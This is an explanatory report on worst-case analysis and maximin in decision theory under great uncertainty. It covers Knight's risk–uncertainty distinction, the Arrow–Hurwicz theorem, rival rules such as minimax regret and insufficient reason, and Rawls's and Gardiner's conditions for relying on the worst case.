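# Worst-Case Analysis Under Great Uncertainty: When It Is Unavoidable and How to Guard It Against Bias

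## What worst-case analysis is and what counts as great uncertainty

Worst-case analysis means judging an option, a safety limit or a plan by the worst outcome it could lead to, without weighting that outcome by its probability. People use it mostly when they cannot get probabilities they trust. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose well among options, though engineers, regulators and emergency planners have their own versions.

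An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) shows how worst-case analysis differs from the usual way of comparing options. Hansson compares methods of storing nuclear waste. The table below shows two of his methods under the three states of the world he considers. Each number is the value of an outcome, so higher is better. Hansson suggests that the values might fall as human exposure to radiation rises.

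| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 |

The usual approach is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ. Hansson gives no probabilities for this table, so suppose geologists estimate the probability of each of the two disasters at 0.0005, which leaves 0.999 for stable rock.

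Method 1: 0.999 × (−1) + 0.0005 × (−100) + 0.0005 × (−100) = −1.099

Method 2: 0.999 × 0 + 0.0005 × (−700) + 0.0005 × (−900) = −0.8

Method 2 scores higher. But if the disasters are ten times as likely, at 0.005 each, Method 1 scores higher, with −1.99 to Method 2's −8.

Now suppose nobody can supply the probabilities, so the sums above cannot be calculated. One rule that still works is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is −100 for Method 1 and −900 for Method 2, so someone following maximin would choose Method 1.

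Under maximin, the stable-rock column matters no more than the probabilities do. Method 2 could be worth a million there instead of zero and maximin would still lead to Method 1. The size of the gap between the worst cases doesn't matter either. If both of Method 2's disaster values were −101, the choice would stay the same. The chooser only has to rank the outcomes, so the rule requires very little information, but following it means giving up any gain, however large, to avoid a worst case that is one unit worse.

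Hansson notes that John von Neumann first proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and that Abraham Wald extended it in 1950 to games against nature. Pessimism is easier to justify when the player faces an intelligent opponent, who, unlike nature, is trying to bring about the player's worst outcome.

### The steps and the uses

In worst-case analysis, the analyst lists the options, lists the outcomes considered possible for each, finds each option's worst outcome, and compares those worst outcomes. Nearly all the judgment goes into the first two steps, since the last two are close to clerical.

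Hansson's full table shows why. It includes a third method, with values of −20, −50 and −110. Maximin still selects Method 1, because its worst case of −100 is ten units better than the third method's. But if someone persuades the people in charge that human intrusion is not a serious possibility, and they remove that column, the three worst cases become −100, −700 and −50, and maximin selects the third method. The choice of method can therefore depend on whether a single outcome is included in the table, so anyone with a stake in the choice has a reason to argue about which outcomes to include.

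Besides helping to choose between options, worst-case analysis can put an upper limit on a probability. Suppose an engineer knows that the load on a component, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages no more than 0.02, and that the component fails at 0.5, but knows nothing else about how the load varies. The engineer wants to find the highest probability of failure consistent with these facts.

*Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) works through a problem of this form. In the worst case compatible with the information, the load is exactly 0.5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, because raising a load part of the way to 0.5, or beyond it, would increase the average without making the load more likely to reach the threshold. The average load is then 0.5p, which cannot exceed 0.02, so p cannot exceed 0.04. In general, if the mean is at most m and the threshold is a, the probability of reaching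 the threshold is at most m/a. This is called the Markov bound.

The 4% is a risk bound, not an estimate. The probability of failure could be anything from zero to 4%. If the regulator tolerates a probability of 5%, the component passes even in the worst case, but if the limit is 1%, the engineer does not have enough information to tell whether it is safe. Owhadi and Scovel would call it unsafe only if the lowest probability compatible with that information were above the limit.

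Emergency planners use the worst case in a third way, to decide how much capacity to have ready. They mostly cannot choose whether a flood comes, so they plan for the worst one they consider possible and estimate how many pumps and hospital beds they might need. Structural engineers do something close to this when they check a building against the worst earthquake within a set limit on magnitude, an approach that Owhadi and Scovel trace to Drenick. The limit matters because it is hard to see how any building would pass without one.

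In all of these uses, the analyst picks the worst case because it is the worst outcome on the list, whereas a forecaster picks what will probably happen. The engineer with the 4% bound does not believe that real loads jump between 0 and 0.5. Some engineers complain that worst-case design is too pessimistic to be practical because, as Owhadi and Scovel explain, it ignores how unlikely it is that unrelated things all go wrong together. If ten independent parts each fail on one day in a hundred, all ten fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days, yet that day is the worst case. It may still be worth planning for if doing so takes little money or effort. But a planner who prepares for it has not predicted it, so the preparation was not necessarily a mistake if that day never comes.

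### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The standard starting point for defining a lack of probabilities is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the American economist Frank Knight. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. Businesses can plan around a hazard they can measure, so he thought only uncertainty could account for profits that competition fails to remove.

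From here on, "risk" means that people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and "uncertainty" means that they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

Knight conceded that when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. People who cite him in support of worst-case analysis tend to leave this out. He wrote that a person turns an opinion into odds, as so many successes in so many trials, and feels about those odds as he would about any others. Feared catastrophes are usually single cases, so the concession seems to count against worst-case analysis, but it is mainly a remark about how people behave. People's willingness to produce a number does not show that the number deserves any weight. Knight himself had a low view of the opinions that people convert into odds, and he thought that ordinary people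 had little sense of what their own opinions were worth.

John Maynard Keynes insisted on a similar distinction in 1921, independently of Knight. According to a comparison quoted in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), Knight defined uncertainty by the degree of belief, whereas Keynes came to define it by how much evidence the belief is based on.

Sunstein dates Keynes's often-quoted lines on uncertainty to 1921, but they come from Keynes (1937), *The General Theory of Employment*, an article answering critics of his book on the same subject. Keynes wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in such cases: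 "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had made the calculation.

Many real situations fall between knowing the probabilities and knowing nothing about them. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty when a probability is known only to lie within a range, such as between 10% and 20%. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a known probability, or risk, while a range of 1% to 99% provides practically no information.

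Even a wide range of probabilities can be enough to show which option has the higher expected value. In the two-method table, Method 2 does if the total chance of disaster is below 1 in 801, and Method 1 does if it is above 1 in 601, however that chance divides between the two disasters. An expert who can say only "somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10" has therefore said enough to favor Method 1. A range of "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" doesn't settle the comparison because it includes both thresholds. Ranges are worth checking in this way before analysts give up on probabilities.

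Ignorance is at the far end, where people can specify neither the outcomes nor their probabilities. Knight came closest to describing it when he mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Terminology varies. Hansson's textbook uses "ignorance" for cases in which the outcomes are known but the probabilities are not, and "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities. This report uses "ignorance" in Sunstein's sense.

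### Great uncertainty

Most decision theory assumes that the options, their possible consequences and the relevant values are known, and that only the probabilities may be unknown. Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, addressed decisions for which this assumption is false. He distinguished four components of great uncertainty, any of which may be present in a decision.

He called the first kind "uncertainty of demarcation", meaning that the decision-makers do not know what all their options are. Hansson's own example is nuclear waste. Somebody may discover the safest way to dispose of it only after it has been buried. People may also disagree about what they are deciding. Waste experts tend to ask where to put the waste from existing reactors, while environmentalists often want to ask how a country should produce and use energy in the first place, which cannot be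 answered by comparing burial methods.

Uncertainty of consequences is the component closest to ignorance. Suppose someone proposes to introduce a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common one and will displace it. Researchers investigate soil erosion, disease and every other specific worry, and rule them all out. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to reject the proposal, because the worm may do some harm that nobody has been able to think of, and which therefore cannot have a column in the table.

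Another kind is uncertainty of reliance, which arises when people cannot tell whether to trust what others, such as experts, tell them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* gives the example of low-dose radiation. A decision about exposure may be a decision under risk for someone who is certain that the current estimates of its effects are accurate, but it is a decision under uncertainty for someone who is not fully convinced. Experts have made mistakes before, and to an outsider the chance that they are wrong again may be the larger part of the danger. Experts often fail to see this.

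The last component is uncertainty of values, which means that the people deciding have not settled precisely enough how good or bad the outcomes are. The exact numbers in the storage table hide this uncertainty. Someone had to choose the −100 for human intrusion, which might harm people living thousands of years from now. More geological research will not settle how much those people's exposure should count against the cost of a safer store today.

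These components often occur together. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) uses nanotechnology as an unusually clear example. Critics feared self-replicating systems that would replace the human race, and enthusiasts expected devices that would clear plaque from arteries. Nobody knew whether these technologies were feasible, what they would look like, or how people would react to them. Hansson observed that each camp recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

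Worst-case analysis is harder to apply under great uncertainty than under plain uncertainty. Maximin does not need probabilities, but it does need a list of options, a list of outcomes, and at least a ranking of how bad the outcomes are. Under great uncertainty, these may be missing too. An analyst can still name the worst outcome that anyone has thought of, but a worse one may be possible.

Waiting for better information is sometimes right, but often it is not an option. In *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn give the example of long-term projections of extreme weather in particular regions, where the inputs for a standard risk analysis or cost-benefit analysis seem to be unobtainable. Governments may have good reason to act before scientists can provide those inputs.

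One well-known response is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The rules differ in strictness. Sunstein discusses a version from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that amounts to following maximin when certain conditions hold.

That leaves three questions for anyone who wants to rely on a worst case. The first is when the method is needed at all. According to Sunstein, a standard view in economics denies that uncertainty of Knight's kind is real, and if that view is right, there is always an expected value to compare. The second is what may count as a worst case. Almost any action could lead to disaster by some route, so a merely possible disaster needs to pass some test before it is added to the table. The third is whether the people who want to go ahead must show that the catastrophe cannot happen,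 or the people who fear it must show that it could.

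## What can be decided when no probabilities are known

Worst-case analysis is one of several decision rules that work without known probabilities, though its defenders often argue that it is the only one. The best support for their argument is a theorem from the early 1950s that eliminates many of the other rules.

### The Arrow–Hurwicz theorem

The economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote up a first version in 1951. Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, describes it as rather inelegant and says that Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped Hurwicz clean it up. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, consider a chooser who knows which outcomes are possible but has no prior information that would single out any state of the world. They call this "complete ignorance". In Sunstein's terms it is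 pure uncertainty, where the chooser cannot give even a range for the probabilities.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states the theorem formally. Write a(s) for the outcome of option a in state s, and C(P) for the options that a rule permits when the menu of options is P. The rule must always permit at least one option, and it must have four properties:

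1. Removing options from a menu does not change the verdict on the rest, as long as at least one permitted option remains. If P ⊆ Q and P ∩ C(Q) ≠ ∅, then C(P) = P ∩ C(Q).
2. The names of the states make no difference. If π relabels the states one-to-one, so that each option a becomes a∘π and the menu P becomes P∘π, then a ∈ C(P) exactly when a∘π ∈ C(P∘π).
3. Duplicate states make no difference. Suppose a(s) = a(t) for every option a in P, and deleting state t turns each a into a′ and P into P′. Then a ∈ C(P) exactly when a′ ∈ C(P′).
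4. If the rule permits an option, it also permits any option on the menu that is at least as good in every state. If a ∈ C(P), b ∈ P and b(s) ≥ a(s) for every s, then b ∈ C(P).

Maskin thinks the third property captures the idea of ignorance better than any other. Suppose a planner splits the state "flood" into "flood on a weekday" and "flood at the weekend", and the day makes no difference to the outcome of any option. The table gains a column, but a flood is no more likely than before.

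The theorem is that a rule with all four properties must rank options only by their worst outcome m and their best outcome M. More precisely, a rule has the four properties if and only if it permits exactly those options whose pairs (m, M) rank highest, under some ranking that places (m₁, M₁) at least as high as (m₂, M₂) whenever m₁ ≥ m₂ and M₁ ≥ M₂.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are two states, and one option yields 0 in the first and 10 in the second, written (0, 10), while another yields (10, 0). Swapping the names of the states turns each option into the other, so they tie by property 2. If we split the first state in two, the options become (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0), which still tie by property 3. Swapping the names of the first and third states turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), so these two also tie. Property 1 lets us chain the ties, so (0, 0, 10) ties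 with (0, 10, 10).

Any other option with the same extremes then ties with these two. For example, in every state, (0, 6, 10) is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10). Since those two options tie, property 4 implies that (0, 6, 10) ties with both. The same argument works with any number from 0 to 10 in place of the 6. Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such plausible axioms produce such a strong restriction.

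Under great uncertainty, people may be unable to list the states and know only the possible outcomes of each option. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, proved a similar theorem for this case. They keep property 1 and replace the others with a single condition. If two options share an outcome, and every other outcome of the first is at least as good as every other outcome of the second, then the first option is at least as good as the second.

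Suppose one option could yield 0, 6 or 10 and another could yield 0 or 10. Setting aside the 10 that they share leaves {0, 6} against {0}, so the first option is at least as good. Setting aside the shared 0 instead leaves {6, 10} against {10}, so the second is at least as good. The two options therefore tie, and the 6 again makes no difference.

### Getting from two extremes to one

The theorem doesn't get us to worst-case analysis, because the best case is still there. Maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, has all four properties too. Hurwicz proposed a family of rules that mix the two extremes:

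H(a) = α × (best outcome of a) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome of a)

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the chooser's optimism. The formula gives maximin when α is 0 and maximax when α is 1.

Suppose a firm is considering building a plant that will lose 90 if parliament passes a certain law and gain 40 if it doesn't. If the firm doesn't build, it gets 0 either way. With α at 0.5, the plant scores 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−90) = −25, so the firm doesn't build. With α at 0.8, it scores 32 − 18 = 14, so the firm builds. The decision changes at α = 9/13, or about 0.69, and the theorem doesn't specify how optimistic the firm should be.

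Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the axioms behind several of these rules and found a premise that removes the best case from consideration. The premise is a convexity condition: if a rule permits two options, it must also permit an option that lies exactly halfway between them in every state. Milnor's result, which Maskin restates, also requires continuity and conditions much like the four above. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, explain the convexity condition as a willingness to toss a coin between two permitted options.

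By the theorem, (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie. The option halfway between them, (0, 5, 5), must then be at least as good as either, although its best case is 5 rather than 10. Repeating the step with (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 0) lowers the best case to 2.5, and further repetition brings it toward zero without ever making the option worse. By continuity, an option with a best case of 10 and a worst case of 0 is therefore no better than a certain 0, so only the worst case matters.

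An optimist can reasonably reject the convexity condition, because both of the original options could yield 10 and the halfway option cannot. So maximin follows only for someone who already thinks that losing this possibility does not make an option worse.

Maskin takes another route, starting from what he calls "weak pessimism". He drops the property about duplicate states and requires that an option win if it is never worse and sometimes better. He also assumes that only the order of the outcomes matters, and that adding states in which all the options do equally well changes nothing. If there are enough distinct levels of outcome, only two rules are left. Leximin compares the worst outcomes, then the second worst if those tie, and so on up. Its optimistic counterpart starts from the best outcomes and works down. Anyone who even once rejects an option for one with a lower best case has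 ruled out the optimistic rule, and so must be using leximin.

A little pessimism seems to commit people to a great deal of it, mostly because of the assumption that only the order of outcomes matters. Under that assumption, no one can say that a large gain outweighs a small loss. A firm that knows its plant would either lose 90 or gain 40 knows the sizes of those outcomes as well as their order, and has no reason to ignore the sizes.

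Even Milnor's axioms do not always require attention to the worst state. Suppose every option yields between −1,000 and −990 if an asteroid strikes and at least −100 otherwise. Maximin would select whichever option does slightly better in the strike. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that the axioms force this result only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If one state is always worse than all the others, a chooser can ignore it without violating the axioms.

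### Ties between unequal options

The theorem has an awkward consequence. Suppose that, out of 100 states, option A yields 10 in 99 and 0 in the last, while option B yields 10 in one and 0 in the other 99. Both have a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of 0, so maximin, maximax and every version of the Hurwicz criterion rank them equally.

Someone who accepts the four properties can defend this up to a point. The number of columns depends on who drew up the table, and another analyst might have described the 99 states as one. If nobody knows anything about the probabilities, "99 out of 100" is not evidence that A will probably do better.

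That defense fails if B's one good state is among A's 99. A is then better than B in 98 states and equally good in the rest, so we can tell that A is the better choice without knowing how likely the states are. But the two options still tie, which violates the principle of strict dominance, under which an option should win if it is never worse than the other and is better in some state.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turned this objection into an impossibility theorem. His proof uses the same chain of ties as the example above, in which (0, 0, 10) tied with (0, 10, 10). The second is better in the middle state and no worse in the others, so no rule can have properties 1 to 3 and also respect strict dominance. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion violate strict dominance, while leximin satisfies it but makes the ranking depend on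 how finely the analyst divides the states.

A simple fix is to discard any strictly dominated option and then apply maximin to the rest, but this violates property 1. When the options are (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0), the revised rule permits both. Adding (0, 10, 10) eliminates the first but not the second, so the new option changes the verdict between the two old ones. This seems a minor flaw, since the new option is a good reason to drop the one it dominates.

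Pettigrew's *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* repairs the Hurwicz criterion by giving some weight to every outcome, in order from worst to best. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, (0, 0, 10) scores 1 and (0, 10, 10) scores 4. The rule respects strict dominance as long as no weight is zero. But the chooser must set a weight for every position in the order, and splitting a state changes the positions.

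If there are infinitely many states, one option can be better than another in every state and still only tie with it under maximin. Suppose option A pays 1/n in state n and option B pays 2/n. B always pays twice as much, but both payoffs approach 0 as n grows, so neither option guarantees any fixed amount above 0. Mosquera and colleagues give an example of this type and do not consider this a problem, because they see the purpose of cautious choice as avoiding disaster rather than getting the best result.

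Even with these patches, maximin gives up any gain, however large, for a slightly better worst case. If option B yields 0.01 in every state, while A still yields 10 in 99 states and 0 in the last, maximin selects B. Strict dominance doesn't rule out B, because B is better in one state. The philosopher John Rawls limited maximin to special circumstances. One is that the chooser cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, which would be true of few people here.

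### Equal probabilities

The oldest rival to these rules is the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Laplace. Under this principle, someone who has no reason to think any state more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely and compare expected values. The firm would therefore assign a probability of one half to the law passing. Building the plant then has an expected value of ½ × (−90) + ½ × 40 = −25, so the firm doesn't build.

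But a law can fail because the government withdraws the bill, the members vote it down, or the session ends before they vote. If the firm lists these cases separately, there are four states instead of two, and the plant scores ¼ × (−90) + ¾ × 40 = 7.5. The firm now builds, though it has learned nothing new about parliament.

Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, tried to show that it follows from two widely accepted axioms of choice. Applied to the firm, his argument would start with a ticket that reverses the plant's outcomes, gaining 40 if the law passes and losing 90 if it doesn't. A firm with no idea which is likelier should be indifferent between the plant and the ticket. If a fair coin decides which of them the firm gets, the toss should then be exactly as good as either. But the toss gives the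 firm a one-half chance of losing 90 and a one-half chance of gaining 40, whatever parliament does. So the plant must be worth the same as a gamble with known probabilities of one half.

Someone who follows maximin will object to the coin. The plant has a worst case of −90. The toss has an expected value of −25 whether or not the law passes, so it protects the firm against not knowing what parliament will do. A cautious firm would therefore prefer the toss to the plant or the ticket alone. Sinn's second axiom, independence, excludes this kind of preference from the start.

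The argument also doesn't determine the list of states. With four states, the same steps give each a probability of one quarter. Sinn accepts this, and discusses the mathematician D'Alembert, who calculated the chance of getting tails at least once in two coin tosses. D'Alembert distinguished three cases (heads first, tails then heads, and tails twice) and got 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4. In Sinn's view, 1/3 for each case was the right assignment for someone who saw no reason to think any of them more plausible, even though such a reason existed.

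When the chooser can't decide between two lists, Sinn averages the probabilities they give. In an example he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, someone draws two balls from an urn that contains either two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. The probability of a mixed pair is 1/3 if these count as three states, but 1/2 if "white, then black" and "black, then white" count separately. Giving each list equal weight, Sinn gets 5/12. That works if there are only two lists, but the firm could write down many, and it would need a reason for averaging over some of them and not others.

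Gustafsson thinks critics have been unfair in holding this problem against equal probabilities alone, because his theorem implies that every plausible rule has it. He suggests treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, though he expects this to multiply the states enormously. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that this would lead to good decisions. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. It could be many other colors, and each color counts as a separate state because, for any two colors, some possible bet would have different outcomes. If every color gets equal probability, the person should bet against black.

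Maximin has an advantage here because splitting a state never changes an option's worst outcome. But adding a new state can change it, as the storage table showed.

### Regret and break-even

Savage also proposed a rule based on regret, which means the difference between what an option yields in a given state and the most that any option would have yielded in that state. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. This is Hansson's full table of storage methods, with the regrets in parentheses:

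| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 (1) | −100 (50) | −100 (0) | 50 |
| Method 2 | 0 (0) | −700 (650) | −900 (800) | 800 |
| Method 3 | −20 (20) | −50 (0) | −110 (10) | 20 |

Maximin selects Method 1, but minimax regret selects Method 3, which is never far behind the best method available. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterward, and note that policy analysts at the RAND Corporation use it often.

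The rule needs more information than maximin does. Ranking the outcomes isn't enough, because regrets are differences. The list of options also has to be complete. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth method that yields 40 if the rock is stable and −1,000 in either disaster. Its largest regret is 950, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the regrets in the stable-rock column to 41 for Method 1 and 60 for Method 3. The largest regrets of those two methods are now 50 and 60, so the decision is reversed and the rule selects Method 1. This sensitivity to added options is a particular weakness under uncertainty of demarcation.

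Break-even analysis avoids these problems when it is available. It involves calculating how high a probability would have to be for an option to be worth choosing, as with the thresholds for the first two storage methods. The firm's plant breaks even if the chance that the law fails is 90/130, or about 69%. The Hurwicz score changed sign at the same value, because with only two outcomes α weights them as a probability would. If the firm's lawyers will say only that the chance is above 75%, that is enough to justify building the plant.

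Sunstein applies the same idea to regulation. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, with no way of telling where. The government should adopt the rule, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Maximin leads to the same choice here, since the rule's worst result is a net gain of $50 million and doing nothing yields zero.

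Break-even analysis works only under bounded uncertainty. In another of Sunstein's examples, the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, and the probabilities are entirely unknown. A break-even point cannot help the regulator here, because there is no evidence about which side of it the true value lies on.

### An opponent who wants the worst

Sometimes the worst outcome deserves attention because somebody is trying to bring it about. Suppose a rival can decide whether parliament passes the law, and the game is zero-sum, so the rival gains exactly what the firm loses. If the firm builds, the rival will have the law passed and the firm will lose 90. The firm can predict this worst case without a probability because it knows what the rival wants.

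When both sides choose at once, a player can sometimes secure a better average result by choosing at random. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Whichever side the first player chooses, the worst case is −1. But if the first player tosses the coin instead, the average result is 0 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold the first player to an average of 0 in the same way. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has such a value, an average result that one player can secure and the other can prevent them from exceeding. A passage quoted in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* describes this solution as generally agreed to be intuitively satisfactory.

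According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald extended maximin to games against nature by treating uncertainty as a player that the cautious chooser assumes is hostile. This works as a method of calculation. But whether a geological fault slips doesn't depend on where engineers have put the waste, so the chooser needs another justification for the rule.

Most human opponents want something other than to do as much harm as possible. A burglar wants the jewelry and will usually leave the house standing, even though a fire would be worse for the owner. An opponent may also lack the knowledge or the means to do the most damage. So a planner should ask what an opponent wants and can do before assuming the worst.

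### Whether people always have probabilities

If people always have probabilities, none of these rules is necessary. The main argument that they do comes from Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected value with probabilities of their own. An observer can work out these probabilities from bets. Someone who will pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the law passes is treating the chance as about 30%, at least if they care only about the small sums of money involved. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, he rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

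This is doubtful as a description of how people behave. Sinn discusses a version of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which a player names a color, black or white, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from an urn matches it. People will typically pay more to play if they know that half the balls are black than if they don't know the mix. But if they had probabilities for the urn with the unknown mix, one of the colors would have a probability of at least one half. They could bet on that color, so they should be willing to pay at least as much for this urn as for the one with the known mix.

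Sinn regards this as a mistake. The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can toss a coin to decide which color to name, and so have exactly a one-half chance of winning from any urn. Sinn adds that people usually agree they made a mistake once an experimenter explains this. They may have been wrong, but if people need an explanation before they behave as if they had probabilities, their behavior is poor evidence that everyone already has them.

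Schwarz goes further and says he doesn't believe there are any real situations in which a decision-maker cannot assign even vague probabilities. He also thinks the rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible. In his example, someone offers you a million pounds unless a discarded plastic bag in a park contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green ink, in which case you owe them a penny. Under maximin, you should refuse. That is absurd because the bag is obviously extremely unlikely to contain the tetrahedron. The example shows that people should not use maximin when they have this kind of information, but it doesn't settle what they should do without it.

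The best-known reply to Savage's side comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes. Elster argues that being able to get a number from someone is no reason to rely on it. A political scientist could certainly be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000, but would anyone act on it? Sunstein adds that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty.

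Elster is right that such numbers are weak evidence. Savage's conditions require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but not to match the world. One minister could put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 5, and both could meet the conditions. Sinn, who doesn't object to using probabilities, similarly complains that Savage's approach doesn't determine which probabilities people should adopt.

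Policymakers who decline to estimate a probability must still choose a policy, and their choice can imply one. Suppose a government will spend $1 million, but not $2 million, to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. If it is comparing expected costs, it is acting as though the chance of disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Stating this range lets other people see and dispute what the policy assumes, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

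Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can often say something like "above 1% and below 5%", and a break-even analysis may then be enough. But he thinks we do face some cases of pure uncertainty now. One of his examples is the chance that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. Most people, he writes, can say only that it is above 0% and below 100%.

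## When the worst case should settle the choice

Not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify maximin, because it still wouldn't be sensible to give up an enormous gain for a slightly better worst case. Its defenders therefore usually add conditions on how bad the worst outcome is and how much the chooser would lose by avoiding it.

### Rawls's conditions

The best-known conditions come from Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book he first published in 1971. Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their place in society, their talents or what they would want from life. He argues that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, much as maximin directs. Critics often treat him as a champion of the rule, but he writes that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".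 Three features of a situation make it plausible, in his view, and he credits the list to William Fellner:

1. The chooser cannot know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls gives an example of how maximin can go wrong otherwise. One option yields either 0 or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, the first could yield 1,000 and the second at most 1, but maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is 0.001 rather than 0. Rawls agrees that following the rule becomes irrational once n is large enough, but he answers that choices this lopsided do not arise when people are designing a real society.

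The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* reverses the verdict by supposing that you need 1/n of whatever the numbers measure to stay alive. The first option might now kill you, while the second certainly won't, so it is reasonable to take the second even if n is 1,000. The numbers are the same as before, but one outcome is now unacceptable and you have much less reason to care about the extra gains.

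The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable to the chooser. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by Hansson that shows why. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would harm animals that drink the water. That harm counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12.

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
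|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, which Hansson defends as the precautionary choice because adding iron could make things worse. He may be right about what "precaution" means, but Rawls's conditions give no support to doing nothing here. The minimum that maximin guarantees is a dead lake, and anyone who wants to save the lake cares a great deal about doing better than that.

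A little algebra shows how the three conditions fit together. Suppose a single event, with probability p, decides how a bold option and a cautious one turn out. If the event doesn't happen, the bold option is better by g. If it does, the bold option is worse by L. The bold option has the higher expected value only if (1 − p)g is greater than pL, which means:

p < g / (g + L)

When the chooser has little to gain (g is small) and the bad outcome is unacceptable (L is large), the threshold is close to zero. For example, if g is 1 and L is 9,999, the bold option is better only if p is below 1 in 10,000. Someone without a reliable estimate of p has no good reason to be confident that it is that low.

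So under Rawls's conditions, a person who compares expected values will often be just as cautious as one who follows maximin. The two differ if the event is extraordinarily unlikely. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that Aldred (2013) took Rawls's "cares very little" to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. In the formula, L is then infinite and the threshold is exactly zero. This reading makes maximin much easier to defend, but it would also forbid accepting even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such an outcome, and few people are that cautious.

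### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to rebuild the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). His opening example, which Sunstein quotes, is a choice between two options. With option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B because its worst outcome is less bad.

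Sunstein points out that A might turn out to be better if we knew the probabilities. Suppose the chance of getting shot under A is only 1 in 10 million, while B will almost certainly bring the slap. If getting shot is as bad as losing $10 million, that risk lowers A's value by $1, so A is worth about $99 and B is worth practically nothing.

But we don't know the probabilities in Gardiner's example. If the same event decides the outcome of both options, g is $50 and L is about $10 million, so A is better only if the chance of the bad outcome is below about 1 in 200,000. Nobody could be confident of that without knowing who has the gun or why, so B is the sensible choice.

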